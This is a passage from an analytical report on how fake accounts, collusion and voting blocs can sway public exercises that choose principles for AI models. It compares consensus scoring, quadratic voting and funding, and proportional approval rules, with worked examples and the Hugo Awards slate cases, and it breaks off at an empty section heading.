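The simulation has the same ambiguity, because its "coordinated" raters never communicate and each follows the same rule separately. If a fifth of the population rejected the other side's good notes out of partisanship alone, the effect would be the same as that of a conspiracy. To tell the two apart, an investigator needs other evidence, such as copied text or accounts that exist for a single purpose.

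There seems to be no published case of organised blocking on the versions run by Meta and TikTok, but this is weak evidence that it does not happen. Truong and colleagues noted in late 2025 that neither company gave researchers access to its data, whereas Indicator investigated a platform that publishes its notes and ratings. Meta's and TikTok's programmes were already large enough to attract attention. TikTok reported more than 80,000 contributors in July 2025, and Meta reported that 70,000 people were writing notes and that it published about 6 per cent of those notes.

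### Giving raters unequal weight

One proposed repair is the quality-sensitive scoring that Goyal and colleagues published in April 2026. It adds a weight, ρ, for each rater to the standard formula:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u × i_n + f_u × f_n

Each rater's weight reflects how closely their past ratings followed the notes' scores, after allowing for generosity and viewpoint. Ratings that ignore quality push the weight towards zero. A penalty pulls all weights towards 1, so new raters start with ordinary influence. In the real data, the median weight was 1.01, with the lowest 1 per cent of raters below 0.48 and the top 1 per cent above 1.45.

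In the running example, the score of the note with 80 per cent support falls from 0.46 to 0.38 when ten accounts in the smaller camp vote against it. If each of those accounts has a weight of 0.5 and every other account has a weight of 1, the score falls only to 0.42 and the note still passes. If the ten accounts have each built up a weight of 0.9, the score falls to 0.39 and the note fails.

The new method also needed 26 to 40 per cent fewer ratings to match the accuracy that the standard formula reached with 20 to 160 ratings per note. The researchers measured accuracy against each method's own later estimate, so a method that settled quickly on the wrong answer would have scored well. They therefore also tested the new method on artificial ratings, where they knew each note's true quality. With 30 per cent bad raters, its error was about a quarter lower than the standard formula's.

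Crude attackers were easy to detect. The researchers replaced the ratings of up to 100,000 real accounts with party-line votes, random votes or constant "Helpful" votes. These accounts received average weights between 0.48 and 0.62, while honest raters averaged at least 1.

Targeted blocking was harder to stop. In the semi-artificial attacks on good notes, the method reduced the movement in the notes' scores by 39 per cent when each bloc had 40 accounts, but by only 8 per cent when it had ten. This is probably because each account in the small blocs cast only ten hostile votes in addition to at least 50 real ones, so its weight hardly changed. An AI exercise would be most likely to face the small attack. The researchers measured how far scores moved, not how many notes would have lost their place, so it isn't clear how many the weights would have saved.

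A more basic worry is that weights of this kind penalise people for honest disagreement. X has used a cruder version since September 2022, requiring new contributors to earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual outcomes. Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Auditors*, found that raters on the minority side of the viewpoint line moved towards the majority after this change. Their share fell from 41.6 to 36.2 per cent, and those who remained were closer to the middle. Among 1,202 people active both before and after the change, the correlation between ratings and shared viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

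This would fit with people having started to vote for the likely winner to protect their standing. It could also have other causes, since Elon Musk took over the company that autumn and the contributors were changing quickly. The researchers partly addressed this by comparing early contributors with new ones, and found that the early ones had moved further. If the incentive was responsible, the system was recording false agreement from the people whose independent opinions it most depended on.

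Goyal and colleagues argue that their weights avoid this problem because the viewpoint term accounts for political disagreement before the software calculates the weight. Their data give this some support, since people with more extreme viewpoints had only slightly lower weights and the average weights for the two sides were 0.98 and 1.01. Alimohammadi and colleagues instead propose giving more influence to people whose ratings the model predicts consistently, even if they disagree with the majority. Goyal and colleagues examined a weighting of this general type and found that it favoured extreme partisans, because people who always vote the party line are the easiest to predict.

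Neither approach fully protects dissent that has little to do with the main political divide. Suppose ten people object to a principle about medical advice because of experiences that others in their camp haven't had. The viewpoint term can't account for their votes, so if they often disagree in this way, their weights will fall. Goyal and colleagues expect that an expert who spots a flaw others have missed will regain influence once later ratings confirm it. That could happen with a factual note, but a principle for an AI model is largely a matter of values, and later evidence may never prove the dissenters right. Goyal and colleagues defend unequal weights as a way of pooling information, which they distinguish from voting, but an exercise that asks the public to choose principles is much closer to a vote.

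### Real minorities and false ones

Organisers of exercises on AI behaviour adopted consensus scores partly to give minorities a veto. Suppose 90 of 100 participants approve the statement "The AI should discuss sacred texts as it would any other book", and ten members of a religious minority reject it. Under a rule like the one in Polis, the ten can block the statement if the software classifies them as a group, and many organisers would want them to have that power.

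Suppose that 90 people approve "The AI should say when a company has paid for a recommendation", and an advertiser runs ten accounts that reject it. If those accounts have voted on the other statements as the religious minority did, the two sets of votes are identical, and so is any score calculated from them. A veto strong enough for the minority to block a statement therefore also lets the advertiser block this one. If the veto is weakened, for instance by counting each group only in proportion to its size, both statements pass with 90 per cent approval.

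Watching the results for signs of suppression works better on a platform than in a single exercise. Truong and colleagues suggest that a sudden fall in the share of one side's notes that get published could reveal a coordinated attack, although the scores used to sort notes by side become less reliable during an attack. A single exercise has no earlier share to compare with, and it is also small. In 2023 there were about 34 votes per statement, so a fifth of the votes was only seven.

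Organisers can treat a veto as a reason to investigate rather than a final result. They could publish the statements that one group blocked and ask that group to explain its objection. The religious minority could probably describe what it fears the chatbot would do. The advertiser could invent a reason too, but would have to defend it in public. Organisers could also allow vetoes only on statements that particularly affect the objecting group, which would include the statement about sacred texts but not the one about paid recommendations. Someone would then have to decide which groups a statement affects, and if that person works for the developer, the minority's protection depends on the company whose model the principles are supposed to govern.

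## How much influence does a fake account buy under quadratic voting?

Quadratic voting protects a minority by letting people put more votes on the issues they care about most, whereas consensus scores do so by letting the minority withhold agreement. Under quadratic voting, ten people with strong feelings about one principle can outvote a larger number who are mildly against it, without having to form a separate opinion group or win support from the other camp. But the rule depends on every account belonging to a different person, and it can fail badly when one person holds several.

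### Why the price is a square

Casting v votes on an issue costs v² credits. The first vote costs 1 credit, the second 3 and the third 5, so the cost of each further vote rises roughly in proportion to the number already cast. A voter who weighs up the cost keeps buying until the next vote costs more than it is worth. A vote is worth how much the voter cares about the result, multiplied by the chance that one vote decides it. If that chance is the same for everyone, a person who cares three times as much buys three times as many votes, so the vote total reflects how much people care overall.

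Other pricing rules don't lead people to buy votes in proportion to how much they care. At a flat price per vote, people who valued a vote above the price would buy as many as they could, and everybody else would buy none. If v votes cost v³ credits, a person who cared nine times as much as another would buy only three times as many votes.

*Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (Georgescu, Fox and colleagues, 2024) explains that Steven Lalley and Glen Weyl proved that charging the square of the number of votes is the only pricing rule that works in this way when voters agree on the chance of being decisive. The proof also assumes that each voter acts alone and uses a single account. According to *Concave is the New Linear* (Bennett, Vander Vos and colleagues, 2026), Lalley and Weyl warned against high-stakes uses without central identity checks.

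In the original design, people bought votes with money. Exercises on AI behaviour instead give everyone the same number of credits, so rich participants can't buy the result. But the votes then show only how much a person cares about one issue compared with the others. Someone who feels strongly about all 20 issues gets the same number of credits as someone who hardly cares about any of them.

### New credits or shared credits

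The value of a fake account depends on whether it comes with its own credits. If every account receives 100, each can cast 10 votes on a single issue, and n accounts can cast 10n. If one person has to divide 100 credits among n accounts, each account has 100/n credits and can cast √(100/n) votes, for a total of n × √(100/n) = 10√n.

| Accounts | Votes if each receives 100 credits | Votes if they share 100 credits |
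|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 4 | 40 | 20 |
| 10 | 100 | 32 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 100 |

Sharing matters mostly on blockchains, where voting power depends on how many tokens an account holds. An exercise that allots credits to each participant, such as Inclusive.AI's, is exposed to the larger gain in the middle column. Someone with one account would need 10,000 credits to cast 100 votes, but someone with ten accounts can cast them with the 1,000 credits those accounts are allotted. The main protection is therefore whatever stops people from registering more than once.

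### Ten accounts against a majority

Suppose the 100 real participants in the running example spread their credits evenly over 20 issues. Each puts 5 credits on every issue, which gives them √5 votes, or about 2.24. If they split 60 to 40 in favour of a statement, it leads by 20 × 2.24, or about 45 votes. Five fake accounts that each spend all 100 credits against the statement cast 50 votes, which is enough to defeat it. With ten such accounts, it loses by about 55 votes.

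Under majority voting, the bloc of ten could defeat a statement that at most 55 of the 100 real participants supported. Here it can defeat one that 72 support, or pass one that only 28 support. The longer the ballot, the greater the advantage of caring about a single issue:

| Issues on the ballot | Votes per participant on each issue | Lead from a 60–40 split | Single-issue accounts needed to reverse it |
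|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 200 | 21 |
| 5 | 4.5 | 89 | 9 |
| 20 | 2.2 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 1 | 20 | 3 |

Real participants wouldn't spread their credits so evenly, but concentrating them doesn't necessarily make the result harder to reverse. If each person picked five of the 20 issues at random, only about 25 people would vote on the statement, with 4.5 votes each. Its expected lead would fall to about 22 votes, and three fake accounts could reverse it.

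Whether the bloc's win counts as capture depends on who is behind the accounts. Ten real people would each have had the same 100 credits as everyone else and would have given up any say on the other 19 issues. Quadratic voting is meant to let people make that choice, so if they voted sincerely, the rule worked as designed. The result may still not be the best one, because the 60 supporters may care about the statement just as much as the ten opponents but have more concerns to divide their credits among.

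If one person runs all ten accounts, they have given nothing up, because they can open an eleventh to vote on the remaining issues. They were entitled to only 10 votes, which would have lost to 45, so this is clearly capture. But the ballots look the same as they would if ten different people had cast them.

The majority could defend itself if it knew about the attack. If the 60 supporters each put 10 credits on the statement instead of 5, they would narrowly beat the other 40 participants and the bloc combined. Showing running totals would make this easier, but it would also let an attacker work out how many accounts to add.

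### Collusion between real people

Real people can get some of the benefits of fake accounts by cooperating. Suppose someone wants 10 votes on an issue and has nine friends who don't mind how it turns out. Casting all 10 votes alone would take 100 credits, but if all ten people cast one vote each, they spend only 10 credits in total. Because each further vote takes more credits than the last, a coalition spends the fewest credits for a given number of votes when its members split them equally.

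In *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting*, Weyl (2015) used the 2008 California referendum on gay marriage to estimate how large a coalition would have to be to do serious damage when people pay for votes with money. If nobody else expected a conspiracy, 3 to 7 of the most strongly motivated people might be enough. If members could save money by quietly buying fewer votes than they had promised, the coalition would need nearly 100 people to hold together. If other voters expected a conspiracy and bought more votes in response, it would take roughly a thousand.

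Weyl applied the same analysis to one person posing as many. One or two dozen false identities could do some damage if nobody expected them, but the attacker would need hundreds of thousands if the public partly anticipated the fraud. He used approximations instead of full proofs, and said he was at least 90 per cent confident in the main results.

These estimates carry over only partly to exercises with fixed credits. Seven people with 100 credits each can cast at most 70 votes on an issue, so they could not swing a vote the size of California's. But two of the deterrents are weaker. Unspent credits are worth nothing afterwards, so members of a coalition can't save money by dropping out, though they may still be tempted to spend their credits on other issues. And in a short exercise with private votes, the other participants would probably never hear about the plan.

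People with different aims can also trade votes. Yu, Gao and colleagues (2025) work out the gain in *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding*. Suppose one person cares only about issue P and another only about issue Q. If each spends 100 credits on their own issue, each issue gets 10 votes. If each puts 50 credits on both issues, each issue gets √50 + √50, or 14.1 votes, which is √2 times as many for the same credits. Ten people with ten separate causes could raise each one from 10 votes to 32 in the same way. That would still fall short of the 45 votes needed in the running example, which ten fake accounts could easily supply.

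Yu and colleagues studied Optimism, a blockchain project that used quadratic voting in the first round of a programme to reward useful software. Optimism selected the voters itself, so they could not split their allotments among several accounts. This kind of vetting removes the advantage of fake accounts, but voters can still trade votes.

But each partner has a reason to cheat. If the person who cares about P accepts the other's help but puts all 100 credits on P, P gets 17.1 votes and Q gets only 7.1. A trade therefore needs trust or some way to check the ballots. *Quadratic voting and collusion*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, describes the standard remedy of keeping votes so private that voters cannot prove how they voted even if they want to. This also makes votes harder to sell. Publishing anonymous ballots afterwards would weaken the protection, because partners could agree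 on an unusual pattern of small votes and then look for it in the data.

Georgescu and colleagues consider a stricter kind of collusion, in which the vote totals stay the same, no member spends more credits and at least one spends fewer. The simplest method is for opponents to withdraw votes that cancel out. If one person plans 5 votes for a statement and another plans 5 against, each can withdraw and have 25 credits to spend elsewhere. Five people planning 7, −9, 5, −1 and 1 votes would spend 157 credits to produce a total of 3. They can get the same total for 5 credits if one person casts two votes and another casts one.

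People who support the same statements can also save credits by exchanging votes, because several votes on one issue cost more than the same number spread over two. In one of Georgescu and colleagues' examples, two voters swap a few votes across three issues. Each issue's vote total stays the same, but one voter's cost falls from 77 credits to 74 and the other's from 102 to 89. Georgescu and colleagues expect such opportunities to be common, because people's priorities rarely match exactly.

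Some of this looks more like ordinary politics than cheating. The LessWrong discussion compares it to the open alliance between the Teamsters, an American trade union, and the civil rights movement. But even when every trader is honest, trading removes information from an exercise meant to measure how strongly people feel. If opponents withdraw their votes in pairs, a bitterly contested statement can look as though nobody cared about it.

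### Why transaction costs don't solve the problem

Blockchain organisations show more clearly what happens when accounts cost little to open. Many give each token one vote, so large holders dominate. Designers have proposed quadratic voting as a remedy, in which an account, or wallet, holding w tokens gets √w votes. Since anybody can open another wallet, a large holder can get around this by splitting tokens across several wallets. Defenders have replied that transaction fees would make splitting too expensive.

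Bennett and colleagues, who work at the financial technology company Circle, tested this reply in a proof published in May 2026. Their model includes a cost for moving tokens into each new wallet, a cost for voting from it, a one-off set-up cost and a minimum balance. If a wallet with m tokens has any voting power, someone with 1,000m tokens can fill 1,000 such wallets, and someone with 2,000m can fill 2,000. Fees reduce the number of wallets, but the attacker's total power still grows at least in proportion to their tokens.

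Bennett and colleagues also worked out the attacker's best strategy under rules that give diminishing returns to larger holdings. Under quadratic voting, if each wallet costs c tokens to create and use, an attacker with a tokens left after set-up can cast about a/(2√c) votes. To do this, the attacker puts c tokens in each wallet, spending half the money on fees and using the other half for voting power.

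If each wallet costs one token, someone with 10,000 tokens could cast 5,000 votes from 5,000 wallets, compared with 100 votes from a single wallet. Raising the cost to four tokens would cut this to 2,500 votes. In either case, doubling the attacker's tokens would double their votes, while an honest holder with one wallet needs four times as many tokens to double theirs. Higher fees make each vote more expensive but don't restore quadratic voting's protection against large holders.

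Bennett and colleagues then replayed 50 recent votes from five blockchain organisations. Under one token, one vote, an attacker at Uniswap, which runs a cryptocurrency exchange, would have needed about $303 million on average to match the combined voting power of everyone who took part. Under quadratic voting, an attacker who split tokens across wallets would have needed about $75,000. The same $75,000 in a single wallet would have bought only 0.38 per cent of the votes required. In the other four organisations, quadratic voting reduced the cost of such an attack by factors of 1,172 to 3,006.

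This hypothetical replay assumes that honest holders would have voted just as much under every rule, although a visible attack might lead more of them to vote. It also assumes that they would have kept their tokens in the same wallets. Even so, the savings are so large that moderately higher turnout wouldn't change the conclusion.

When every account gets the same number of credits, voting power doesn't depend on tokens, but the outcome is similar. If accounts cost $5 each and each casts 10 votes on an issue, $50 buys 100 votes and $500 buys 1,000. The price stays at $0.50 per vote, although the quadratic rule was supposed to make it rise with each additional vote.

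Besides tying accounts to verified people, Bennett and colleagues suggest requiring proposals to pass two tests under different rules. An AI exercise could require a statement to win both the quadratic vote and a simple count of participants. In the running example, this would stop the bloc of ten from passing a statement with 28 real supporters, because only 38 of the 110 accounts would back it. The bloc could still defeat a statement with 72 supporters, because failing either test is enough. Consensus scores likewise make it harder to promote a statement but not to block one.

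### When the prize is money

The most extensive use of the quadratic idea outside voting seems to be at Gitcoin, a crowdfunding platform that supports open-source software and similar projects. It uses quadratic funding, a method that Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) introduced in *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*. Donors give their own money, and a sponsor adds a subsidy. A project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its donations:

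F = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

Under quadratic funding, a project receives $100 if one person gives $100, but $10,000 if a hundred people give $1 each, because wide support attracts a much larger subsidy. Pretending to be several people is therefore even more rewarding than in a vote, since dividing a fixed sum among n accounts multiplies the funding by n, whereas under quadratic voting it multiplies the votes by only √n.

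In quadratic funding, an attacker can profit from fake accounts. Buterin and colleagues imagine a fund that scales the formula's payouts down to a tenth. If one person poses as 20 donors and gives x dollars from each account, they pay 20x and their project receives 40x. The project may be nothing more than the fraudster's own bank account, in which case they keep the 20x difference. Someone who rigs a vote on AI principles gets no cash from it, so they have to want the principle enough to pay for the accounts.

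This kind of fraud is harder for a group of real people to sustain than for one person with many accounts, because each member of the group can gain by cheating the others. In another of Buterin and colleagues' examples, 100 people each give $1,000 to a sham project, which receives $1 million and pays each of them $10,000. If one member secretly gives nothing, the project still receives $980,100. That member's share falls by $199, but they save $1,000. Every member has the same incentive, so the scheme is likely to fail.

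Gitcoin's experience provides only limited evidence about fake accounts. For *Fair Decisions through Plurality*, Miller, Weyl and Kanich (2025) interviewed eight volunteers who had helped run Gitcoin's funding rounds. Six complained that quadratic funding favoured the most popular or best-marketed projects, and a seventh worried about fraud and fake accounts. The study does not count fake accounts or estimate how much money they took.

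To counter fake accounts, Gitcoin introduced an identity check called Gitcoin Passport. It asked users to link one or more social media accounts and pay some tokens, according to *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024). Gitcoin's results from that period therefore don't show what would happen in a vote without such a defence. They are also more informative about promoting an option than about blocking one, because donors could support projects but not vote against them.

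### Discounting connected accounts

Gitcoin's other response was to reduce the weight of support from people who seem to be connected. Miller, Weyl and Erichsen (2023) make the case for this in *Designing Pluralistic Mechanisms for Quadratic Funding*, arguing that planned manipulation is mathematically no different from the natural coordination of friends or colleagues. Both break quadratic funding's assumption that people act independently. A project with support from a varied set of people should therefore get more funding than a project with the same amount of support from a close-knit group.

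The ordinary subsidy is based on pairs of donors. Two people who give $1 each add $2 to it, so ten such donors, who make 45 pairs, add $90. The new rule uses pairs of groups instead. For each pair, it counts only donations from people who belong to just one of the two groups, and the pair adds to the subsidy only if both groups have such donations. The table shows the subsidy for ten donations of $1, before the platform scales it to fit its budget.

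| How the ten donors are connected | Subsidy |
|---|---|
| Each in a separate group | $90 |
| Two groups of five | $10 |
| All in one group | $0 |

Gitcoin had little information about who knew whom, so it used donation records to group donors. Everyone who gave to a project joined that project's group, weighted by the share of their donations that went to it. Ten fake accounts that give only to one project would therefore earn it no subsidy on their own.

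But an attacker can avoid some of the discount by making the accounts look different. Suppose each of the ten gives 50 cents to the target and 50 cents to a different unrelated project. The formula would give the target a subsidy of $22.50, compared with $45 under the old rule, so the discount removes only half. Spreading the other 50 cents over more projects would reduce the discount further. This is similar to synthetic consensus on Community Notes, where an attacker builds up different voting records on several accounts before using them together.

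Volunteers who ran funding rounds largely approved of the change. Between late 2023 and 2025, 32 of 38 rounds used the new rule, alone or blended with the old one, and all eight interviewees thought it distributed money better. Miller and colleagues helped design the rule, so they had an interest in its success, but the organisers of each round were free to keep the old one.

Interviewees also described drawbacks for real communities. One pointed out that donors who independently favour the same projects lose influence because their records look alike. Four of the eight worried that the rule gave people less reason to take part, since a donation no longer guaranteed a larger subsidy and campaigning for a project brought in less. Two others thought the rule encouraged people to look beyond their own projects.

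Applying the discount to votes is at an early stage. Miller's *A Case Study in Plural Governance Design* suggests using the approach for decisions about AI alignment. The Plurality Network, a volunteer group, has built a version of quadratic voting that adjusts for where people work and, half-jokingly, for their political ideology as classified in the video game *Civilization VI*.

A simple version of the discount would add up the credits of everyone in a group before taking the square root. In the running example, the bloc's ten accounts would have 1,000 credits between them, and their influence would fall from 100 votes to 32. If everyone else still counted as an individual, the statement would survive, because its lead of 45 votes is larger than the bloc's 32. Ten members of a disability organisation who voted the same way would lose just as much influence.

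The result also depends heavily on how organisers draw the groups. If they treat the two real camps as groups too, the 60 supporters' 300 credits on the statement count as 17 votes, and the 40 opponents' 200 credits count as 14. The discount, which was meant to weaken a small bloc, then weakens the majority much more. The majority's lead shrinks to about 3 votes, and the bloc's 32 votes easily overturn it.

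*New Online Communities* (2023) points out that such defences work only to the extent that somebody can vouch for who belongs to which group. Participants could lie about their workplace, and voting records are easy to fake with enough preparation. If organisers had proof that one person ran all ten accounts, they could close nine of them. They would need the discount only when they weren't sure, and it might then apply mainly to real people who agree with one another.

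## Can a bloc take more than its share of a proportional slate?

Consensus scores and quadratic voting add up support for each statement separately. A proportional rule scores the whole list at once, so a group that already has one favourite on the list has a weaker claim to the next place. This makes it hard for a bloc to win every place, but it also guarantees a place to any group that is large enough, even one made up of fake accounts.

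### How the places are shared

The obvious way to choose k statements is top-k approval voting, in which participants approve as many statements as they like and the k with the most approvals win. Aziz, Brill and colleagues (2014) point out in *Justified Representation in Approval-Based Committee Voting* that if 51 per cent of voters approve the same k options and everyone else approves a different set, the 51 per cent take every place.

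The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed proportional approval voting (PAV) in the 1890s. It gives less weight to participants who already have a statement they like on the slate. A participant adds 1 point to a slate's score for the first statement on it that they approve, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on. The slate with the highest total wins.

Peters (2021), in *Proportionality and Strategyproofness in Multiwinner Elections*, gives an example with nine voters and three places. Five voters approve a, b and c, and the other four approve only d.

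| Slate | Points from the five | Points from the four | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = 9.2 | 0 | 9.2 |
| a, b, d | 5 × (1 + 1/2) = 7.5 | 4 | 11.5 |

Top-k approval voting picks a, b and c, which have five approvals each. PAV replaces one of them with d.

Aziz and colleagues call the missing guarantee justified representation. If at least n/k of the n voters all approve one statement, at least one of those voters must approve something on the slate. Here n/k is three, and the slate a, b, c fails the condition because none of the four supporters of d approves anything on it. PAV always meets this condition. It also meets a stronger one, under which a bloc that votes identically for enough statements gets two places if it has 2n/k members, three if it has 3n/k, and so on.

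Finding the best PAV slate can take a computer impractically long when there are many statements. A quicker version picks statements one at a time, but it can break the guarantee when the slate has six or more places. *Phragmén's Voting Methods and Justified Representation* (Brill, Janson and colleagues, 2021) studies an alternative from the same period that is quick and keeps the guarantee. Each chosen statement creates one unit of "load", which its supporters share. At each step, the rule adds the statement that keeps the highest load on any voter as low as possible. Some blockchain networks use this rule to elect the operators who confirm transactions.

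### What fake accounts gain

The number n includes fake accounts. With 100 real participants, ten places and b fake accounts that vote alike, the bloc is sure of one place when b is at least (100 + b)/10, and of ℓ places when b is at least ℓ(100 + b)/10.

| Places out of ten | Fake accounts that guarantee them |
|---|---|
| 1 | 12 |
| 2 | 25 |
| 3 | 43 |
| 4 | 67 |
| 5 | 100 |

Taking half the list therefore requires as many fake accounts as there are real people. PAV actually requires slightly fewer, because Aziz and colleagues' proofs also work with a smaller quota of just over n/(k + 1). With that quota, 11 accounts are enough for one place and 84 for five. The bloc of ten in the running example is one account short of a guaranteed place. If the two real camps approve entirely different statements, the bloc ties with them for the last two places.

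This is a much better result for the organisers than under quadratic voting, where five accounts could be enough to overturn a 60–40 majority. But the longer the list, the fewer accounts are needed to win one place. On a list of 75 principles, the length of the public list in 2023, 14 fake accounts among about 1,000 real participants would guarantee a place.

A bloc can use that place for a statement that every real participant detests. Approval ballots have no "against" option, so the opposition of the other 100 people makes no difference. Blocking a statement is harder than getting one in, though the reverse is true in Polis. On a proportional slate, the bloc can keep a statement out only by filling places with other statements, and the ones it pushes out will be those that were closest to losing anyway.

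Proportional rules were designed largely for parliaments, where the majority can outvote an extremist with one seat. A principle on a published list doesn't face another vote. If a developer trains a model on the whole list, one planted principle in ten could do real harm even though the bloc received no more than its share.

### When everyone else's votes scatter

Under top-k approval voting, a well-organised bloc can take far more than its share. Quinn and Schneier (2016), in *A Proportional Voting System for Awards Nominations Resistant to Voting Blocs*, imagine 1,000 voters filling five places. Eight hundred choose an average of three favourites each from the same 20 candidates, and each candidate gets between 80 and 160 votes. The other 200 all vote for the same five candidates, who get 200 votes each, so a fifth of the voters fill all five places.

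Something similar happened in 2015 at the Hugo Awards, annual science fiction prizes decided by the paying members of a convention called Worldcon. Members could nominate up to five works in each category, and the five with the most nominations became finalists. Members then ranked the finalists to choose a winner. In 2013 the novelist Larry Correia began encouraging readers of his blog to sign up and vote. By 2015 two overlapping campaigns, the Sad Puppies and the Rabid Puppies, were publishing lists of works for their followers to nominate.

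Works from the two lists initially took all five places in seven of the 17 categories. After withdrawals and rulings on eligibility, the news site File 770 (2015) counted 59 finalists from the lists and 26 others. The campaigns therefore had 69 per cent of the places, but a much smaller share of the voters. Quinn found in *E Pluribus Hugo Tested With Anonymized 2015 Data* that about 300 ballots in a typical category named more works from the lists than from elsewhere, and only half of those named works from the lists alone. In Best Novelette, a category for medium-length stories, ballots naming mostly works from the lists were 29 per cent of the total.

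The other 71 per cent, or about 740 people, had no common plan. Only 24 per cent of them nominated any of the five most popular works outside the lists. So about 180 people backed works with a realistic chance, compared with roughly 300 who favoured the lists.

The campaigners were real people who had paid to vote, so better identity checks would not have stopped them. The second round of voting limited the damage. Members could rank "No Award" above any finalist, and it came first in five categories, as many times as in the previous half-century. The only winner from the campaigners' lists was the film *Guardians of the Galaxy*, which would almost certainly have been a finalist without them. An exercise that publishes its results as soon as it has counted the votes has no second round to limit the damage.

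### The replacement rule

Fans developed E Pluribus Hugo, a new way of counting nominations, in online discussions that Schneier started. Quinn put together the final design during those discussions. Each ballot is worth one point, split equally among the works on it that are still in the running. In each round, the two works with the fewest points are compared, and the one with fewer nominations is eliminated, until only the finalists are left.

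Suppose 40 people are choosing five finalists. Ten of them nominate the same five works. The other 30 nominate one work each, giving four works nine, eight, seven and six nominations. Under the old rule, the bloc's five works have ten nominations each and take all five places. Under the new rule, each of them starts with only 2 points. The two lowest-scoring works are then both from the bloc in each round, and one of them is eliminated, assuming that small differences between ballots break the ties. When only two of the bloc's works are left, they have 5 points each, less than the 6 points of the weakest rival, so one more is eliminated. The bloc, a quarter of the voters, ends up with one of the five finalists.

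Quinn and Schneier considered using points alone, which would have weakened the 2015 campaigns slightly more but given people a reason to nominate only one work, so that it got their whole point. Using the number of nominations to settle each comparison reduces that incentive.

In a recount of the 2015 ballots, the campaigns would have lost one finalist in each of six categories and two in each of two others. Every category recounted would have had at least one finalist from outside the campaigns' lists, but the campaigns would still have had most of the places in many categories. The recount left out one category because its entries were too inconsistent.

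They also added an artificial bloc to the 2014 ballots, whose members all voted for the same five works that nobody else had nominated. The table shows how large the bloc had to be, as a share of all voters, to win three or more of the five places reliably. The stricter version gives each work a smaller fraction of a point (1/3 instead of 1/2 when two are left on a ballot, 1/5 instead of 1/3 when three are left).

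| Finalists won | Old rule | E Pluribus Hugo | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 10.5% | 26% | 35% |
| 4 of 5 | 12.5% | 36.5% | 49% |
| 5 of 5 | 19% | 54% | 66% |

Even under E Pluribus Hugo, about a quarter of the voters could win three fifths of the places, because the rule can share places only among ballots that still have a work in the running, and most of the majority's ballots don't. In Best Novelette in 2015, 14 well-chosen extra nominations would have produced another finalist from outside the lists. With nominations spread in the usual way, it would have taken about 600, or some 200 more voters. Schneier (2016) concluded in *Analyzing EPH* that the rule weakens a slate "by about one candidate" and that any further weakening depends on more people outside the bloc voting.

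### What happened after the change

Worldcon members approved the new rule in 2015 and ratified it in 2016, so the 2016 nominations still used the old one. Theodore Beale, who ran the Rabid Puppies campaign, got 61 of his picks onto that year's ballot. In 2017 he recommended only 22, usually one per category. Sixteen had enough support to make the ballot, and 11 remained after eligibility checks, according to File 770's *Will E Pluribus Hugo Survive Re-Ratification?* (2022).

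The article argues for keeping the rule, but it also reports that Beale gave the rule as his reason for changing strategy. His campaign had adapted by seeking about as many finalists as the rule would give it. Another change probably contributed. Worldcon 75's *2017 Hugo report #2* (2017) explains that each category now had six finalists while members could still nominate only five works, so a single list of five could no longer fill a category. Nicholas Whyte, who ran the 2017 awards, concluded that the new count made it much harder for a slate to get more than one finalist, but relatively easier for a work to become a finalist if many people had nominated it without listing any others.

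Some members disliked the rule because they couldn't easily check the count by hand, but in 2022 members voted 59 to 26 to renew it (Standlee, *2022 WSFS Business Meeting Summary*, 2022). It was still in use for the 2024 Hugo voting (Locus, *Complete 2024 Hugo Voting*, 2024).

Fake accounts also affected the awards in 2024, this time in the final vote, which uses a different count. The organisers, Glasgow 2024 (2024), disallowed 377 ballots and counted the other 3,436. The fakes were about 10 per cent of the total, close to the bloc's share in the running example. Some were easy to spot. Reactor's *Glasgow 2024 Worldcon Disqualifies 377 Fraudulent Hugo Votes* (2024) quotes Whyte describing a run of voters whose second names differed only in the first letter. The organisers could discard these ballots because no real members had cast them. They could not do the same in 2015, because those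 campaigners were real members.

The Hugos are a fair test of what a committed bloc will do, but their nominating votes are spread more widely than votes in most exercises on AI behaviour. Hugo nominators choose from everything published in a year, whereas Polis shows people statements and asks for a reaction, and many statements get broad support. A bloc of ten among 1,000 people could not sweep a top-k list on which the typical winner had hundreds of approvals. A sweep becomes possible again if participants can approve only a few statements, or vote on only a small part of a long list.

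### Leaving a safe statement off the ballot

One advantage of top-k approval voting over proportional rules is that nobody can get more of their approved statements onto the list by misreporting what they approve. Under PAV, people can gain by free-riding, that is, by leaving a statement off their ballot because enough others will support it.

Peters gives an example with five voters and three places. Suppose all five approve "Admit to being an AI" (a) and "Never help plan violence" (b). Three of them also approve "Keep answers short" (c), and the other two approve "Explain every step" (d).

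| Slate | Score if everyone is honest | Score if one supporter of d approves only d |
|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 8.50 | 7.00 |
| a, b, d | 8.17 | 7.33 |

If everyone votes honestly, proportional approval voting (PAV) selects statements a, b and c. If one supporter of d pretends not to support a and b, PAV treats that person as having nothing on the slate and replaces c with d. The free-rider then gets a, b and d, all three statements they wanted.

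If both supporters of d try it, the slates {a, b, d}, {a, c, d} and {b, c, d} tie at 6.5 points. A rule against helping to plan violence could then lose its place, depending on how the organisers break ties, even though all five people want it. Even if it keeps its place, the published results would show three supporters instead of five.

A bloc can gain much more than one person can. Suppose the running example has ten places, and all 100 real participants approve the same nine statements. Sixty of them also approve statement Y. The ten members of the bloc approve the nine as well, but they want the last place to go to statement X, which nobody else supports.

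If everyone votes honestly, each supporter of X or Y already has nine approved statements on the slate, so a tenth is worth only 1/10 of a point to each of them. Y adds 6 points and X adds 1, so Y gets the place. If the bloc's members approve only X, X is worth a full point to each of them. X then adds 10 points and beats Y, which has six times as many supporters.

The bloc's ten voters out of 110 fall just short of the n/k needed to guarantee a place, so the bloc has taken more than its guaranteed share here. Under top-k approval voting, Y would have won by 60 approvals to 10. PAV protects a list from a bloc when other people's votes scatter, as at the Hugos, but it can make the last places easier to capture when nearly everyone agrees on the rest. Y's supporters could also defend it by free-riding, but the uncontroversial statements would then start to lose approvals.

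### Peters's theorem

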